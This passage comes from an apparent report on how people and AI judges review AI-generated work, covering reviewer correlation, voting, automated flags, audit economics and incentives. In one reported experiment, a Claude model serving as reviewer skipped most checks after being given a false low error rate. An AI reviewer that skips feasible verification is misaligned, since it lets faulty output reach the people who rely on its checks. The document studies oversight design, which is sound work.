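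A reviewer who judges each case before seeing the AI's answer can concentrate on the cases where they disagree. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, she is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases they will disagree on 26, and these include eight of the AI's ten mistakes. She still has to examine the 26 carefully, since the AI is right in 18 of them and she would lose accuracy by always trusting herself.

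In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's answer did, but that people tended to dislike the most effective designs. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. It also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. All three forcing designs tested there failed, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can even make automation bias worse. Recchia and colleagues' participants also judged first, and still did no better than they would have by copying GPT-4's answers.

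A reviewer can comply with a forcing design by typing a quick guess and then accepting the machine's answer, which may explain some of the failures. The design should work best for people, such as radiologists, who have a real opinion and the means to settle a disagreement with the machine. A layperson answering questions about surgery has neither.

Judging first also takes the most time on the tasks where AI is most useful for saving it. A reviewer can give a diagnosis or a mark in a moment, but would have to write a whole 50-page report to produce an independent version of it. A quicker alternative would be for reviewers to list, before opening the draft, what a sound output must contain. A programmer who had written "subtract refunds" on such a list would have been more likely to test a refund, which many participants in *Looks Fine to Me* never did. Nobody seems to have tested this alternative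 on programmers.

Explanations can help too if they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the exact sentence in a source meets that condition, while a page of fluent reasoning usually doesn't.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only with faults that the first one misses and the second does not. If each misses a share m of the faults, the share that both miss is

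m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is what both would miss if their mistakes were unrelated. The second is the extra overlap that comes from finding the same faults hard. With m at 30%, they both miss 9% if their misses are independent, 19.5% if ρ is 0.5, and the full 30% if ρ is 1. An organisation can measure ρ with planted errors. If two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 planted faults and 18 of those are the same, ρ is (0.18 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.43.

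Reviewers' misses are more correlated when targets are rare, because rarity makes everyone reluctant to flag. Chen and Howe report that when Wolfe and colleagues had two people search the same images, the pair missed as many targets as the better searcher would have missed alone.

Majority voting can miss more faults than individual review, because reviewers who miss a fault can outvote the few who see it. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students classified blood cells. When blasts made up 10% of the images, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average, and the majority vote of seven people missed more. If each person has probability p of being right and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is smaller than p when p is below one half, as it is for a fault that reviewers usually miss.

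Treating any one flag as enough avoids this but produces more false alarms. Two independent reviewers with false-alarm rates of 5% will together flag nearly 10% of sound items. The breast-screening service's third reader removes some of these false alarms but can also overrule a correct flag. Suppose m is 30%, ρ is 0.5, and the third reader confirms 80% of the faults that only one reader flagged. The system then misses about 24% of faults, not much better than a single reader's 30%.

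Paying for a second reviewer makes more sense if the two look for different things. One could check the references while the other reads the methods, or only one of them could see the machine's answer. Two people who start from the same wrong suggestion are likely to miss the same fault.

### Software first, people second

Software can search everything without tiring and leave people to confirm what it flags, as ACL did with references and critique models do with code. Reviewers then see faults often enough to stay ready for them, but nobody checks what the software passes.

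AI judges often overlook omissions, and Fox and colleagues show how serious this can be for AI-written notes of medical consultations. In three published audits, omissions made up 54 to 86% of the errors in such notes. Some of the judges in Fox and colleagues' study flagged 40 to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete ones. Changing the wording or asking the judge eight times did not make its flags usable.

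Restructuring the task did help. The judge first listed the facts in the transcript of the consultation, then checked whether each one appeared in the note. One version checked each fact separately and caught 24.6% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Another did everything in a single request and caught 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note. The two versions had similar sensitivity (d′ of 1.24 and 1.20), so the second caught more mainly because it flagged omissions more readily. Most of these judges ran without step-by-step reasoning. A judge from another model family that did reason caught about 20% of omissions even without the restructuring, with a false-alarm rate of 1 to 4%.

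Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes, 100 of them with an omission, and uses the cheaper version, which flags 37 of those 100 and about 56 complete notes. A doctor who reads only the 93 flagged notes will miss the other 63 omissions, however careful she is. The physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a clinic that stopped reading unflagged notes would lose a check that people can perform.

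#### A simulation of benefit payments

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, compared ways of dividing such work. SNAP is the American programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the programme's cost, so they have good reason to double-check cases before paying. The simulation used official records of past errors and compared three approaches:

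- **Risk-based:** a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error, and staff search the riskiest ones.
- **AI-based:** a language model reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies, which staff then check.
- **Combined:** staff check the flags first, in order of risk, and then search the riskiest cases without flags.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the AI-based approach brought 19 below that level, the risk-based approach 25 and the combined approach 26. Flags alone failed in places such as Massachusetts because many errors there leave no trace in the file. If an applicant never mentions a second job, for example, the documents can be consistent and still wrong. Where both the risk-based and combined approaches succeeded, the risk-based one typically cost about seven times as much.

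Nobody has built the AI tool, so its accuracy is an assumption. Chohlas-Wood assumed that it would flag 80% of the errors visible in the files, that 80% of its flags would be real, and that a reviewer would need five minutes per flag and correct 80% of the real errors. That is about eight minutes of staff time per corrected error. An ordinary search of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time when there is an error. If one in five of the parts searched has an error, each correction takes an average of 100 minutes.

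Much of the cost advantage therefore follows from the assumptions, although the combined approach remained cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood changed them. The number of jurisdictions that flags alone could bring below 6% varied much more, from 14 to 27, depending on which errors the AI could detect. The argument for still searching some unflagged cases is stronger than any of the cost figures, because it holds whenever there is a kind of error the software misses.

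### Fewer reviews, chosen better

An organisation that can't check everything properly has to decide what to check and for how long. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives an answer from the theory of search. Let q be the share of drafts that are faulty and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find a fault. A reviewer who checks for V minutes then misses a fault with probability e^(−V/κ). Repairing a fault she finds costs R minutes, and a fault that escapes costs c minutes later on. The expected cost of a draft is

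V + q(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + qe^(−V/κ)c

which is lowest when

qe^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R)

The left side is the share of drafts that go out with a fault, and the right side does not contain q, the AI's error rate. If a reviewer follows this rule, the same share of drafts will therefore go out with a fault whether the AI is wrong 30% of the time or 3%. A better AI saves her time but doesn't make the result safer until q falls below κ / (c − R), when checking stops being worthwhile.

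The stakes make a large difference. The table assumes that 1% of drafts are faulty, κ is five minutes and a repair takes ten minutes. Its last column shows how many randomly chosen drafts someone must check, without finding a fault, to be 95% confident that the error rate is low enough to stop checking.

| Cost of an escaped fault | Error rate below which checking doesn't pay | Best checking time per draft | Clean audits needed before stopping |
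|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | none | 29 |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | about 1 minute | 352 |
| 100 hours | 0.08% | about 12 minutes | about 3,600 |

The last column is roughly three divided by the acceptable error rate. These figures hold only if auditors find every fault. If they find only 70%, an organisation needs about 500 audits instead of 352. It would also have to start the audits again when it changes the model or the kind of work.

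#### A test with AI reviewers

This rule requires the reviewer to know how often the AI is wrong. Lijo tested what happens when the reviewer doesn't know this, but all of his reviewers were AI models, so the results are not direct evidence about people. A Claude model checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from company accounts. Some briefs had one planted wrong figure. The model could look up the line each figure came from. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so looking up every figure saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

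When reviewers were correctly told that 2% of drafts were faulty, they checked nothing in three out of four reviews. That was sensible, because a full check took 27 minutes and the expected damage from not checking was equivalent to 12 minutes. When the rate was 10% or higher, they checked everything in every review.

In another test, 30% of drafts were faulty, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No wrong figures got through when the model had the true rate. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of losses from escaped errors. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

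People form an impression of how reliable a tool is and check its output accordingly, though they may not adjust precisely to a stated error rate. Random audits can correct a mistaken impression because they measure the error rate on a fair sample of drafts, including ones that looked fine.

#### Giving reviewers a reason to check

The harm from a missed fault often falls on someone other than the reviewer. Suppose a check takes a reviewer five minutes and catches 70% of faults, and 1% of outputs are faulty. Her employer audits 10% of her approvals and penalises her for any fault it finds. Checking one output then reduces her chance of a penalty by 0.07 percentage points (1% × 70% × 10%). The penalty would have to be as bad for her as losing about 119 hours of her time before checking was worth the five minutes.

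With planted errors, a much smaller penalty is enough, because the employer learns of every planted error the reviewer misses. If 3% of outputs contain one, a penalty worth about four hours is enough. Auditing the check itself allows an even smaller penalty. If the reviewer must leave evidence of her check, such as printed copies of the cited cases, a 10% audit can reveal that she skipped it even when the output was sound, and a penalty worth 50 minutes is enough.

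Penalizing only misses also encourages people to flag everything, so an employer would have to count false alarms too. Incentives may also not overcome the effect of rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding some targets more than others improved people's detection of rare ones, but how often a target appeared affected their search more than the reward did.

### Matching the design to the cause

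| Why people miss the fault | What is likely to help | What is unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| They suspect nothing | Automatic flags on specific items | A general reminder to be careful |
| Faults are rare | Balanced feedback, or flags that bring the faulty items together | A second person doing the same search |
| They are attending to something else | A separate pass for each kind of fault | More time for a single pass |
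| They defer to the machine | Judging first, or seeing evidence without a verdict | A second person who sees the same verdict |
| They lack the skill | A reviewer who knows the subject, or a tool that supplies the missing evidence | Anything that only makes people flag more |

The row on attention has the least evidence behind it. The case for separate passes rests on two findings: radiologists looking for nodules overlooked a gorilla, and listing facts before checking them helped AI judges find omissions. Neither result shows how much separate passes would help people who review AI output, and each extra pass takes time.

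An organisation that doesn't know why its reviewers miss faults can plant similar faults under different conditions and compare how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 30% of planted fake references in ordinary work. If they catch 90% when asked to check the references, they have the skill but weren't looking. If they catch only 35%, they need better tools or training. The organisation can show the machine's verdict to only some reviewers to test whether they defer to it, and vary the number of planted faults to test whether reviewers miss more when faults are rare. It must also record false alarms in each comparison.
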